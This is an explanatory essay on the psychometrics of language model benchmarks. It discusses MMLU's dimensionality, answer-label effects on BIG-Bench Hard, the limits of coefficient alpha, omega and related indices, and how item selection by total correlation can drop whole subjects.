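MMLU has almost the same proportions as the invented test of history and algebra. Its designers classified 19 of its 57 subjects as science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and the other 38 subjects contain 77.55 percent of its 14,042 items. If history made up exactly that share of the invented test, the ranking of the two models would reverse, with X scoring 73.27 and Y scoring 73.35.

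Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested whether the STEM and non-STEM subjects measure the same ability. They used the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, including some duplicates, ranging from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters. Their statistical model gave each language model a STEM ability and a non-STEM ability, and each item depended only on the ability for its own group. The estimated correlation between the two abilities was 0.965, so they share 93 percent of their variance.

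As a second check, they correlated scores on STEM and non-STEM subsets of equal length and corrected for measurement noise. The corrected correlation was 0.977, and it stayed below 1 in all 200 random splits, so the two abilities are only slightly distinct.

*Multidimensional IRT and the Cost of Dimensionality Misspecification*, from the InterModel Vigorish, explains that the predictive accuracy a one-ability model loses depends on how correlated the abilities are and how the items load on them. Paquin and Jain measured this loss on MMLU by hiding 5 percent of the answers and predicting them. The two-ability model beat the one-ability model by 243.6 units of log-likelihood over 703,696 hidden answers. The difference is statistically clear, at about eight standard errors, but it is only 0.00035 per answer. On average, the two-ability model gave the actual outcomes a probability only about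 0.035 percent higher in relative terms.

A single score is enough for most models, because about 83.5 percent had STEM and non-STEM abilities within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The exceptions were models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its non-STEM ability.

Paquin and Jain draw a stronger conclusion, that MMLU's total mostly measures recall of facts rather than reasoning. The correlation does not settle this because both groups of subjects mix the two abilities. The STEM group includes college biology, which requires a lot of recall, and excludes formal logic. If STEM scores reflected reasoning and recall in proportions of 70 to 30, and non-STEM scores reflected them 30 to 70, a correlation of 0.80 between reasoning and recall would produce a correlation of 0.965 between the two groups. MMLU could measure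 two fairly distinct abilities that this division of subjects mostly hides.

Paquin and Jain also found that a higher density of named entities went with greater difficulty in STEM questions but made no difference outside STEM. Of the nine text features they compared, this was the only one whose relationship with difficulty differed between the groups under their strictest test. This suggests that questions in the two groups are hard for partly different reasons. But questions that are hard for different reasons can still rank models in the same order, and Paquin and Jain acknowledge that this result does not show that models have two separate abilities.

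They also estimated what happens when someone uses the total score to choose a model for STEM work. Of the top 50 models by total score, 46 were also in the top 50 on non-STEM items, but only 39 were in the top 50 on STEM items. The top 50 by total score therefore left out 11 of the top 50 models on STEM items, or 22 percent.

Much of this displacement has nothing to do with STEM. The STEM section has only 3,153 items, and a shorter test gives noisier scores. When Paquin and Jain drew random sets of the same number of items from the whole benchmark, the displacement was 14.4 percent. When they drew whole subjects at random, it was 22.4 percent, about the same as for STEM. This suggests that models have strengths in particular subjects, and that almost any large group of subjects would reorder the top 50 about as much. Paquin and Jain therefore present the 22 percent as a problem for people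 choosing models, not as evidence of two abilities.

The total score's ranking agreed more closely with the non-STEM ranking than with the STEM ranking. On a measure of rank agreement that gives more weight to the top places, the total scored 0.989 with the non-STEM items and 0.963 with the STEM items. Cutting the non-STEM section to 3,153 items reduced its figure to 0.976, so test length accounts for about half of the gap.

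### Models with the same total on BIG-Bench Hard

On other benchmarks, models with nearly equal totals can differ much more in which items they get right. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, by Luo and colleagues, covers 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A fine-tuned version of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model got 3,253 items right and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 3,239, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was correct.

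Phi and DeepSeek disagree on 37 percent of the items, but that alone is not evidence of different abilities. Two models that each had a 56 percent chance on every item and answered independently would disagree on 49 percent. The scores on individual tasks are better evidence. On a task about the order of adjectives, Phi scored 92 percent and DeepSeek 56 percent. On a task about geometric shapes, Phi scored 22 percent and DeepSeek 56 percent. With 250 items per task, luck rarely moves a score by more than about 6 points.

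Luo and colleagues study such differences with a latent space item response model, or LSIRM, which places models and items together on a two-dimensional map. The formula is

log-odds of success = θ + β − distance

where θ is the model's overall level, β is the item's easiness, and the distance is measured between the model's point and the item's point on the map. Suppose two models both have θ = 2 and all items have β = 0. The first model is at a distance of 1 from the adjective items and 3 from the geometry items, and the second is the other way round. The first then has a 73 percent chance on each adjective item and a 27 percent chance on each geometry item. The second has the reverse, and with equal numbers of items both average 50 percent.

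The analyst does not have to name any abilities beforehand. The fitting procedure places items close together on a map when the same models do unusually well on them, and models close together when they do well on the same items. The axes have no meaning, since rotating the map leaves every distance unchanged. To interpret the map, someone has to find out what neighbouring items have in common.

On BBH, neighbouring items often had the same correct answer. A task about following directions split into two clusters, one of 145 items whose answer is "No" and one of 105 whose answer is "Yes". In Web of Lies, a task about working out who is telling the truth, a model called BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. We would expect this pattern if BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No", although the data record only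 whether answers were correct. The models scored 49 and 51 percent on the task, which looks like similar, mediocre reasoning ability.

To measure how much such tendencies affect the scores, Luo and colleagues added to the formula a term for each pairing of a model with one of 41 possible correct answers, such as "Yes", "No" or "A". The term is positive if the model does better than expected on items with that answer. Averaged over all the items, these terms raised Phi's score by 0.84 on the log-odds scale and lowered DeepSeek's by 1.30. Subtracting them while keeping every other estimate fixed dropped Phi from rank 396 to 814 and raised DeepSeek from 344 to 97.

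These two models are extreme examples. The median move was 61 places, but only 30 of the top 50 models stayed in the top 50. The result also depends on how the analyst defines the answer terms. With a separate term for each combination of task and answer, the median move was 22 places, and 43 of the top 50 stayed.

The map also improved predictions after Luo and colleagues accounted for tasks and correct answers. In a separate analysis of 100 models, adding it reduced the average prediction error on hidden answers from 0.354 to 0.332 on the log-likelihood scale. That gain of 0.022 per answer is about sixty times the gain from adding a second ability on MMLU. The comparison is rough because the map is a more flexible model and the pools differ, but it suggests that a single number leaves out much more on BBH than on MMLU.

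It is less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. A model's answer term can include a habit of choosing one label, a preference for options in a certain position, and real skill at the kind of question that tends to have that answer. Luo and colleagues checked their adjustment on 17 models and 2,399 items from four benchmarks. They compared rankings based on the labels that models chose, such as "A" or "B", with a ranking based on the full text of the options, shown without labels. The rank correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after they removed the label effects.

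## How a high average correlation can hide separate abilities

Paquin and Jain and Luo and colleagues fitted statistical models to millions of answers to find out how well one number describes a language model. A much quicker check is to average the correlations between all pairs of items, or to report coefficient alpha, which depends only on that average and the number of items. Alpha estimates reliability, but researchers often treat a high value as evidence that the items measure the same thing. Sijtsma (2009) observes that researchers use alpha for this purpose more often than to estimate reliability.

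### How alpha works

For k items with an average correlation of r, standardised alpha is

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose a test has ten items, each with a variance of 1, and the correlations between different items average 0.30. The variance of the total score is the sum of all the entries in the 10 × 10 correlation table. The ten diagonal entries are each item's correlation with itself, which is 1, and the other 90 average 0.30, so the total has a variance of 10 + 27 = 37. Some of the variance on the diagonal comes from luck or from something peculiar to one item. To remove it, the formula for alpha replaces each diagonal 1 with 0.30, assuming that an item would have that correlation with a new item of the same kind. The entries then add up to 30, so alpha is 30/37, or 0.81.

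Ordinary alpha uses covariances instead of correlations. It is appropriate when the score is the number of correct answers, because items with pass rates near 50 percent vary more and influence the total more. Ordinary and standardised alpha agree when all items have the same standard deviation. In the small matrix of six models and four items from the first section, the average correlation is 0.38, standardised alpha is 0.71 and ordinary alpha is 0.70.

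### Three tests with the same alpha

Suppose three tests have ten items each. The first has only algebra items, and every pair of items has a correlation of 0.30. The second and third each have five algebra items and five history items. For the second test, algebra and history ability are weakly related in the pool, so items from the same subject have a correlation of 0.50 and items from different subjects 0.14. For the third, the two abilities are unrelated, and the correlations are 0.675 and 0. Each mixed test has 20 pairs within a subject and 25 between subjects, so the average correlation is (20 × 0.50 + 25 × 0.14) / 45 = 0.30 for the second test and (20 × 0.675 + 25 × 0) / 45 = 0.30 for the third.

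| | One ability | Two related abilities | Two unrelated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a subject | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| Correlation between subjects | – | 0.14 | 0 |
| Average correlation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Alpha | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Item-total correlation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Second eigenvalue | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Omega hierarchical | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0 |

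The item-total correlations are equal because every item's correlations with the other nine add up to 2.7. Adding the item's own variance of 1 gives a covariance of 3.7 with the total, and dividing by the total's standard deviation of 6.08 gives 0.61. The item-rest correlation is 0.49 for every item in all three tests, above the usual cut-off of 0.30, so a builder who screened the items one by one would not flag any of them.

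However, the totals mean different things. In the algebra test, models' scores on any five items correlate at 0.68 with their scores on the other five. In the mixed tests, algebra and history scores correlate at 0.23 when the abilities are related and at zero when they are not.

Alpha hides this because it averages over every way of dividing the test in half. *What Is Coefficient Alpha?* (Cortina, 1993) explains that ordinary alpha equals the mean of all split-half reliabilities. Each of these is 4 times the covariance of the two half-scores, divided by the variance of the total score. Ten items can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. In the algebra test, every split gives 0.81. In the test with unrelated abilities, 100 splits put three items from one subject and two from the other in each half, and these give 0.88. Another 25 divide each subject's items four to one and give 0.58.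 The last one separates algebra from history and gives zero. The mean of these 126 values is also 0.81.

### Eigenvalues

Each eigenvalue of a correlation matrix is the variance of a weighted sum of the standardised items, where the squared weights add up to 1. The largest eigenvalue is the highest variance that any such sum can have. The second largest is the highest variance among the sums that are uncorrelated with the sum with the highest variance. The eigenvalues for ten items always add up to 10.

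In all three tests, giving every item the same weight produces the highest possible variance, 37/10 = 3.7. Analysts call this sum the first component, and it therefore accounts for 37 percent of the variance in each test. That percentage alone is not enough to determine whether a test measures one ability or two.

The difference appears in the second eigenvalue. In the mixed tests, the second sum has positive weights on the algebra items and equal negative weights on the history items, so it measures how much better a model is at algebra than at history. Its variance is 2.3 when the abilities are related and 3.7 when they are unrelated. The latter equals the variance of the total, because models differ as much in their balance between the subjects as in their overall level. In the algebra test, the same kind of contrast between two sets of five items has a variance of 0.7, less than that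 of a single item.

Analysts therefore often look for a first eigenvalue that is much larger than the second. Sijtsma points out that nobody has settled how much larger it needs to be. Estimated eigenvalues also vary by chance in a small pool, and the formal tests of dimensionality described in a later section try to account for this.

### Omega hierarchical

Omega hierarchical is the share of the total score's variance that comes from a general factor, one that affects every item. To calculate it, analysts add up the items' loadings on the general factor, square the sum, and divide by the variance of the total score.

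In the algebra test, each item has a loading of 0.548 on the single factor, since 0.548² = 0.30. The ten loadings add up to 5.48, and 5.48² is 30, so omega hierarchical is 30/37, or 0.81. This equals alpha because one ability accounts for everything the items share.

In the test with related abilities, each item has a loading of 0.374 on a general factor and 0.60 on a group factor for its own subject. Two items from different subjects share only the general factor, so their correlation is 0.374² = 0.14. Two items from the same subject also share the group factor, which adds 0.36, for a correlation of 0.50. The general loadings sum to 3.74. Omega hierarchical is the square of that sum, 14, divided by the variance of the total score, 37, which gives 0.38. The two group factors account for 18/37 of the variance, or 0.49, so most of the consistent variance in the total score is specific to one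 subject or the other. With unrelated abilities there is no general factor, so omega hierarchical is zero.

Omega total is the share of variance that comes from the general and group factors together. It is 0.81 for the algebra test, 0.86 for the test with related abilities and 0.91 for the test with unrelated abilities. The test with two unrelated abilities therefore has the most reliable total, provided that every new version keeps five items from each subject.

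The value of 0.38 holds only if both subjects depend equally on the general factor. If the general factor is instead algebra ability itself, and only history has a group factor, the correlations between items are the same but omega hierarchical rises to 0.55. With only two groups of items, we cannot tell from the data which version is right. Revelle and Condon note that the usual method of calculating omega hierarchical needs at least three lower-level factors and therefore at least six items.

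### What the average leaves out

Many different sets of correlations have the same average. *Part II* (Sijtsma and Pfadt, 2021), a follow-up to the 2009 article, states that the information about dimensionality is in the distribution of the covariances between items, while alpha depends only on their mean. The standard deviation of the 45 correlations is zero in the algebra test, 0.18 in the test with related abilities, and 0.34 in the test with unrelated abilities.

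Cortina proposed a statistic that divides this spread, measured as the standard deviation of the correlations, by the square root of one less than the number of item pairs. The result is zero when all correlations are equal and about 0.03 and 0.05 for the two mixed tests. Cortina treats a large value as a symptom of several abilities but not as proof. For a given spread, the statistic shrinks as a test gets longer, so the standard deviation itself is more useful on a long benchmark. For example, if a 500-item test had correlations with a standard deviation of 0.34, the statistic would be below 0.001.

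The spread of the correlations can also mislead when used alone. If a test measures one ability with five items that have a loading of 0.8 and five that have a loading of 0.2, two strong items correlate at 0.64, a strong and a weak item at 0.16, and two weak items at 0.04. The standard deviation of the correlations is 0.22, higher than in the test with two related abilities, although a single ability accounts for all of them.

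The pattern of the correlations separates the two cases. Under a single factor, each correlation is the product of two loadings. For two strong items and two weak ones, multiplying the correlation of the strong pair by that of the weak pair gives 0.64 × 0.04 = 0.0256. Pairing each strong item with a weak one gives 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256. The products must match for any four items because each contains the same four loadings. In the test with related abilities, the products differ, so no single ability can produce its correlations. Two algebra items and two history items give 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 when we pair them by subject and 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.02 when we pair across subjects.

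### Published demonstrations

Cortina compared two four-item tests whose items had an average correlation of 0.30. In one, every correlation was 0.30. In the other, the items formed two pairs, with correlations of 0.70 within a pair and 0.10 between pairs. Alpha was 0.63 for both. If someone wrote a new version of the second test with two items of each kind, scores on the two versions would correlate at 0.84, well above alpha.

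The five-factor test of Green, Lissitz and Mulaik had an alpha of 0.81. As Cortina describes its design, two thirds of the correlations were 0.45 and the rest were zero, so the average was 0.30, the same as in the three tests above. The largest eigenvalue is also the same, at 3.7, and the next four are 1.45 each. No factor affected all ten items. Cortina attributes the high alpha to the items' communalities, the shares of each item's variance that come from common factors. These were 0.90, so there was little item-specific variance to make the total inconsistent.

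Sijtsma compared three six-item tests that measured different numbers of abilities but all had an alpha of 0.53. The first had three unrelated pairs of items, with a correlation of 0.80 within each pair. The second had two unrelated sets of three items, with correlations of 0.40 within each set, and the third had a single set of six, with correlations of 0.16. Sijtsma also calculated each test's greatest lower bound, the lowest reliability consistent with its covariances. It was 0.89 for the three pairs, 0.67 for the two sets of three and 0.53 for the single set, so alpha understated reliability most for the test with the most abilities.

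A low alpha doesn't show that a test measures several abilities, either. Sijtsma constructed seven six-item tests that each measured exactly one ability. As the correlations between items decreased from 0.60 to 0.04 across the tests, alpha fell from 0.90 to 0.20. In the test with the lowest correlations, the first two eigenvalues were 1.20 and 0.96, which many researchers would wrongly read as a sign that each item measured something different.

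Sijtsma also reports that the psychologist Neal Schmitt, in a 1996 critique, warned against using alpha to correct correlations for measurement error. The correction divides a correlation by the square root of the reliability. If the test with three pairs correlated 0.60 with an error-free measure, the corrected correlation would be 0.82 using alpha and 0.64 using the greatest lower bound.

### How test length raises alpha

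As long as the average correlation is positive, adding items of the same kind pushes alpha towards 1:

| Average correlation | 10 items | 50 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.995 |

A high alpha on a long test does reflect a more consistent total score, because luck on individual items cancels out. But this happens whether the items measure one ability or many. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, 50 on each of ten unrelated subjects, with a correlation of 0.30 between items on the same subject. Only about a tenth of the pairs share a subject, so the average correlation is about 0.03, but alpha is 0.94. On a benchmark with as many items as MMLU (14,042), an average correlation of 0.01 is enough for an alpha of 0.99.

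Cortina calculated the same effect for shorter tests, in which the items on each ability had an average correlation of 0.50 and the abilities were unrelated:

| Number of abilities | 6 items | 12 items | 18 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

At any fixed test length, alpha falls as the number of abilities rises. But an 18-item test of three unrelated abilities has a higher alpha than a six-item test of two, and it would meet the common requirement of at least 0.70. Cho and Kim (2015), in *Cronbach's Coefficient Alpha*, list that requirement among six common misconceptions about alpha. Cortina points out that an alpha of 0.80 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.57 in a three-item test but only 0.28 in a ten-item test. Cortina adds that the reliability a test needs depends on how fine a distinction its users want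 to make. A college admissions test might easily separate scores of 450 and 750 but not scores of 749 and 750.

Adding more algebra and history items to the test with related abilities moves alpha and omega total toward 1, but omega hierarchical rises only from 0.38 toward a ceiling of 0.44. That ceiling is the general factor's share of the variance that the items have in common, 14/(14 + 18).

### The index u

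Revelle and Condon proposed an index of unidimensionality, u, meant not to depend on test length. It is the product of two measures of fit, both calculated from the observed correlations.

The first measure is ρc (rho-c), for congeneric fit. The analyst finds the single factor that best reproduces the correlations, then subtracts the predicted correlations from the observed ones. Dividing the sum of the squared differences by the sum of the squared correlations gives the proportion that one factor fails to reproduce, and ρc is 1 minus that proportion. The second measure, τ (tau), is calculated the same way, except that the predicted value for every pair is the average correlation. It equals 1 only if all the correlations are identical.

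For the algebra test, both measures are 1, so u is 1. For the test with related abilities, the best single factor predicts a correlation of 0.30 for every pair, so both measures are 0.74 and u is 0.54. For the test with unrelated abilities, the best single factor reproduces one subject's correlations perfectly and none of the other's, so ρc is 0.50, τ is 0.44 and u is 0.22.

Revelle and Condon simulated the answers of 500 people to tests with known structures. Some of their results were:

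| Simulated test | Items | Alpha | Omega hierarchical | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability, loadings 0.5 to 0.7 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| One ability, loadings 0.5 to 0.7 | 24 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One ability, loadings 0.3 to 0.7 | 24 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Two unrelated abilities | 6 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Two unrelated abilities | 24 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Alpha rose with test length for both kinds of test, but u did not. The omega hierarchical estimate of 0.11 for a 24-item test of one ability is far below the true value of about 0.93. The estimation method fits group factors even when none exist, and it can assign them variance that belongs to the general factor. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence of several abilities unless the group factors make sense given the items' content.

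In another set of simulations, Revelle and Condon varied how strongly three related abilities depended on a general factor. The strength of that dependence correlated 0.96 with u, 0.93 with omega hierarchical, and 0.83 with the comparative fit index, a standard measure of how much better a one-factor model fits than a model with no correlations. The index hardly changed when the dependence was below 0.5, so it could not distinguish a weak general factor from none.

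They also used real answers from 2,800 people to a 25-item personality questionnaire that measures five traits. When they combined items from two, three or all five traits into one scale, alpha and omega total were between 0.71 and 0.84, which looks respectable, but u and omega hierarchical were between 0.30 and 0.41.

The main weakness of u is that τ falls whenever items differ in their loadings, even if they all measure one ability. The test with five loadings of 0.8 and five of 0.2 has a ρc of 1 and a τ of 0.55, so its u is 0.55, almost the same as for the test with two related abilities. This matters for benchmarks because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of their safety benchmarks. A builder who wants to know only whether one ability is enough should look at ρc on its own. The simulations also used at least 100 people, and many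 benchmark matrices have fewer than 100 models.

### The dispute over what alpha is for

Sijtsma argues that alpha's only legitimate use is as a lower bound on reliability. Apart from sampling error, a test's reliability is at least as high as its alpha, and the two are equal only if the items' true scores differ by no more than a constant. Sijtsma and Pfadt note that this condition always fails for right-or-wrong items with different pass rates, so alpha is strictly lower than reliability for practically every benchmark.

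Alpha can be far lower than reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt imagine adding up people's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar level. The three measurements are almost unrelated, so alpha is near zero, but repeating them would give nearly the same sum, so reliability is near 1. For tests that measure approximately one ability, Sijtsma and colleagues found a gap of no more than a few hundredths in simulations. Sijtsma and Pfadt consider a slightly low estimate useful because it guards against optimism, since people have an interest in reporting high values when, for example, a publisher requires high reliability before accepting their test.

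Working from the definitions in the 1951 article by the psychologist Lee Cronbach that made alpha popular, Davenport, Davison and colleagues (2015) argue in *Reliability, Dimensionality, and Internal Consistency as Defined by Cronbach* that reliability, internal consistency and dimensionality are distinct but mathematically related. They recommend a separate index for each. As an example of how they are related, standardised alpha and the number of items together determine the average correlation between items, which is 0.29 for ten items with an alpha of 0.80. They also argue that a test's total score can be reliable and interpretable even if the test measures more than one ability. Revelle and Condon quote their example of the ACT, a US college admissions exam whose composite score combines English, mathematics, reading and science.

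Sijtsma replied in *Delimiting coefficient alpha from internal consistency and unidimensionality* that these two properties matter only when the theory of the attribute implies them, which is not true of every attribute. On this view, a test builder must first decide whether the construct is a single ability and then check the items against that decision. Davenport and colleagues answered in *Easier Said Than Done* (2016) that they did not disagree with Sijtsma's main points. Both sides accept that a high alpha does not establish that a test measures one ability. They differ mostly over whether explaining reliability, internal consistency and unidimensionality together helps, given how often researchers confuse them.

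Ellis (2021), in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, defends another interpretation of alpha, which treats the items as a random sample from a larger domain. Alpha then estimates how well the total score generalises to other items from that domain. This explains why the test with unrelated abilities has an alpha of 0.81 but an omega total of 0.91. A new version with exactly five algebra and five history items would measure the same mixture, so its scores would agree closely with the original's. A new random draw might contain seven algebra items and three history items, and its scores would agree less well. Generalisation to the domain is sensible to estimate for a benchmark that samples its questions from a large question bank, but alpha does not measure how many abilities the bank covers.

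Cortina suggests examining the structure of the correlations first and then using alpha to measure how strong the common factor is, an order that fits all of these positions. *Coefficient Alpha* (2006) also recommends examining dimensionality first if the test is supposed to measure one ability.

### Average correlations between 0.2 and 0.4

Builders of short psychological scales often aim for an average inter-item correlation between about 0.2 and 0.4, which gives a ten-item test an alpha between about 0.71 and 0.87. If a single ability accounts for the correlations and all items load on it equally, that ability explains 20 to 40 percent of each item's variance. A short test with a lower average correlation gives inconsistent total scores, while one with a higher average covers less of the construct because its items increasingly repeat one another.

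The rule therefore concerns consistency and redundancy and does not help in counting abilities. The three tests above all have an average correlation of 0.30, in the middle of the range. A ten-item test of two unrelated abilities satisfies the rule whenever items on the same subject correlate between 0.45 and 0.90.

The lower limit also makes little sense for long benchmarks. With 500 items, an average correlation of 0.02 gives an alpha of 0.91, so a broad benchmark of that length can have a low average correlation and still rank models consistently.

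The average also depends on the kind of correlation used. If two items have a tetrachoric correlation of 0.30 and both have pass rates of 50 percent, the plain correlation between their right-or-wrong scores is 0.19. If one of the pass rates is 90 percent, the plain correlation is 0.14. A benchmark could therefore be inside the range by one method and outside it by the other, with the same items and answers.

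Finally, the average correlation depends on the models in the pool. The earlier pool of strong and weak models, with 80 and 20 percent chances of answering each item correctly, produced a correlation of 0.36. If those chances were 60 and 40 percent, the same items would have a correlation of 0.04, although they would still measure only one ability.

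## What is lost when items are chosen by their correlation with the total

Builders who want a shorter benchmark often keep the items that correlate most highly with the total score. If the benchmark measures several abilities, this rule favours the ability with the most items and can remove the others entirely.

Suppose a benchmark has 14 algebra items and 6 history items, each scaled to have variance 1. Two items from the same subject have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different subjects have a correlation of 0.1. An algebra item's covariance with the total is then 1 + 13 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.1 = 8.1, and a history item's is 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 14 × 0.1 = 4.9. Dividing by the standard deviation of the total, 11.95, gives item-total correlations of 0.68 for algebra and 0.41 for history. A builder who keeps the ten items with the highest correlations therefore keeps only algebra items.

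| | All 20 items | Best ten by item-total correlation | Seven algebra, three history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.820 |
| Correlation with the 20-item total | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with the 14 algebra items | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with the 6 history items | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

The ten algebra items have a slightly higher alpha than the full benchmark at half the length, and their score correlates at 0.91 with the full total. But the correlation with the history items drops from 0.54 to 0.18. The selection in the last column keeps the original proportions of the two subjects. It has the lowest alpha, but it preserves both the total and the history scores better than the ten algebra items do.

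The change matters most for models with unusual profiles. We expect a model that is average in algebra and two standard deviations above average in history to score 0.71 standard deviations above the mean on the full benchmark, which is about 24th place among 100 models. On the ten algebra items, we expect it to rank in the middle.

None of the discarded items looked faulty. Their item-rest correlation was 0.34, above the usual cut-off of 0.30.

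### Why the majority ability wins

The gap between the two covariances, 8.1 − 4.9 = 3.2, equals the difference in the number of items (14 − 6 = 8) multiplied by the difference between the two correlations (0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4). An algebra item has a higher item-total correlation because there are 13 other algebra items, while a history item has only five others like it. How well an item measures its own subject has little effect. Even if all six history items correlated perfectly with one another, each would have a covariance of 7.4 with the total, below the 8.1 of the algebra items.

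Repeating the selection makes the problem worse because every history item that leaves also lowers the correlations of those that remain. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn describe a common procedure of this kind in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* (2017). The builder calculates what alpha would be without each item, removes the item whose absence gives the highest alpha, and starts again with the remaining items. In the example, this procedure removes the history items one by one:

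| History items left | Item-rest correlation of a history item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.908 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.911 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.916 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.924 |
| 0 | – | 0.933 |

Alpha rises with each removal, so the builder has no reason to stop until every history item is gone. After two removals, the remaining history items' correlations with the total also fall below the 0.30 cut-off, although the questions are unchanged.

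Even an equal split of ten items on each subject is unstable. All the item-total correlations are the same, so chance decides which item is removed first. If it is a history item, the covariances with the total become 6.4 for algebra items and 6.0 for history items. The next item removed is then also from history, and this continues until no history items are left.

Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, compared rules for selecting items, using answers from 520 people to 241 questions about health. A search algorithm compiled three tests of 75 questions, with 15 from each of five domains. It optimized one test for consistency, one for broad coverage (measured by low and varied correlations between items), and one for both.

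In the consistent version, 12 of the 15 questions on health-promoting behaviour were about nutrition, and the test had no questions left on drug consumption or personal hygiene. About three in ten questions had "vitamin C" as the correct answer. The broad version kept all these topics, but a general health factor explained only 0.38 of the variance, compared with 0.69 in the consistent version. The version that aimed for both reached 0.63, so it kept most of the consistency while losing less content. The consistent and broad versions shared fewer questions than two random selections would, and only six questions were in all three versions.

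### Redundant items

Selection by correlation also favours near-duplicates. Suppose a pool has seven different questions and an eighth question in three wordings. Any two different questions correlate at 0.3, and any two of the wordings correlate at 0.9. The item-total correlation is 0.77 for each of the wordings and 0.58 for the other items, so a builder who keeps the five items with the highest correlations keeps all three wordings.

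Alpha is 0.82 for these five items and 0.68 for five different questions. However, the total of these five items correlates only 0.72 with the ability that all the questions measure, compared with 0.83 for the five different questions. The score is more consistent because one question now makes up three fifths of it, a small-scale example of Cattell's "bloated specific". For this reason, Boyle (1991), in *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?*, argued that "internal consistency" is a misnomer, since a high value may only mean that the same item appears several times in different words.

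Language model benchmarks are prone to this because their builders often generate questions from templates or with other models. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) used language models to write questions about the features of Kiswahili and English that matter for teaching children to read, then selected questions partly by discrimination. An expert reviewed the 150 selected Kiswahili questions and dropped 12, most of which tested a feature that another question covered.

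Items can also be redundant without similar wording, if they share a format or an answer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. In one of its tasks, the model reads facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and works out what a particular animal is afraid of. A factor analysis grouped the puzzles into three clusters that followed the correct answers. One contained only puzzles whose answer is "sheep", another almost only "wolf", and the third mostly "mouse" and "cat". Models apparently differed in which animal they tended to name. A builder who kept the puzzles with the highest correlations with the total could end up with a test of how often a model names one animal.

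### The attenuation paradox

Even when all the items measure one ability, increasing the correlations between them makes a test more reliable, but beyond some point it also makes the test a worse measure of that ability. The psychologist Jane Loevinger drew attention to this problem in 1954 and called it the attenuation paradox.

Suppose ten items depend equally on one normally distributed ability, and each has a pass rate of 50 percent. As the tetrachoric correlation between the items increases, alpha keeps rising, but the correlation between the total and the ability rises and then falls:

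| Tetrachoric correlation between items | Alpha | Correlation of the total with the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In the last row, every model that passes one item passes all ten, so each total is either 0 or 10 and shows only whether a model is in the stronger or weaker half of the pool. Items of varied difficulty avoid this because each one divides the pool at a different point.

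Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the ordinary correlation coefficient is unsuitable here and that analysts should use one that allows for a curved relationship. Such a coefficient narrows the range in which the paradox appears but does not eliminate it.

Steger and colleagues use the same name for the loss of content in tests such as their consistent health test. But the mechanisms differ, since varying the difficulty of the algebra items would not bring back the history items.

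Loss of content matters most when people use a score to predict something else. Suppose five items each have a correlation of 0.3 with some outcome. If the items have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, their total has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome and alpha is 0.56. If they have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, alpha rises to 0.88 but the correlation with the outcome falls to 0.36, because the items repeat more of the same information. Smits and colleagues saw this effect when they used 242 patients' answers to choose five of ten questions about depression in two ways. One set had the highest alpha, and the other had the total that best predicted a clinical diagnosis. Only one question was in both sets, and the predictive set included the question with the lowest item-rest correlation of all ten.

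Lee Anna Clark and David Watson recommended in 1995 that builders aim for moderate correlations between items, from about 0.15 to 0.50, with lower values for broader constructs. They wanted nearly all the individual correlations to be in that range, not only the average. The benchmark of algebra and history items has an average correlation of 0.32, which is within that range, but 84 of its 190 pairs have a correlation of 0.1. A builder who also checked the individual correlations would notice the split between the two subjects before removing any items.

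### How developers shorten language model benchmarks

Current methods mostly select items by Fisher information, the information an item gives about a model's ability. Fisher information depends on the square of an item's discrimination, so selecting by it more strongly favors the ability that most items measure than selecting by item-total correlation does.

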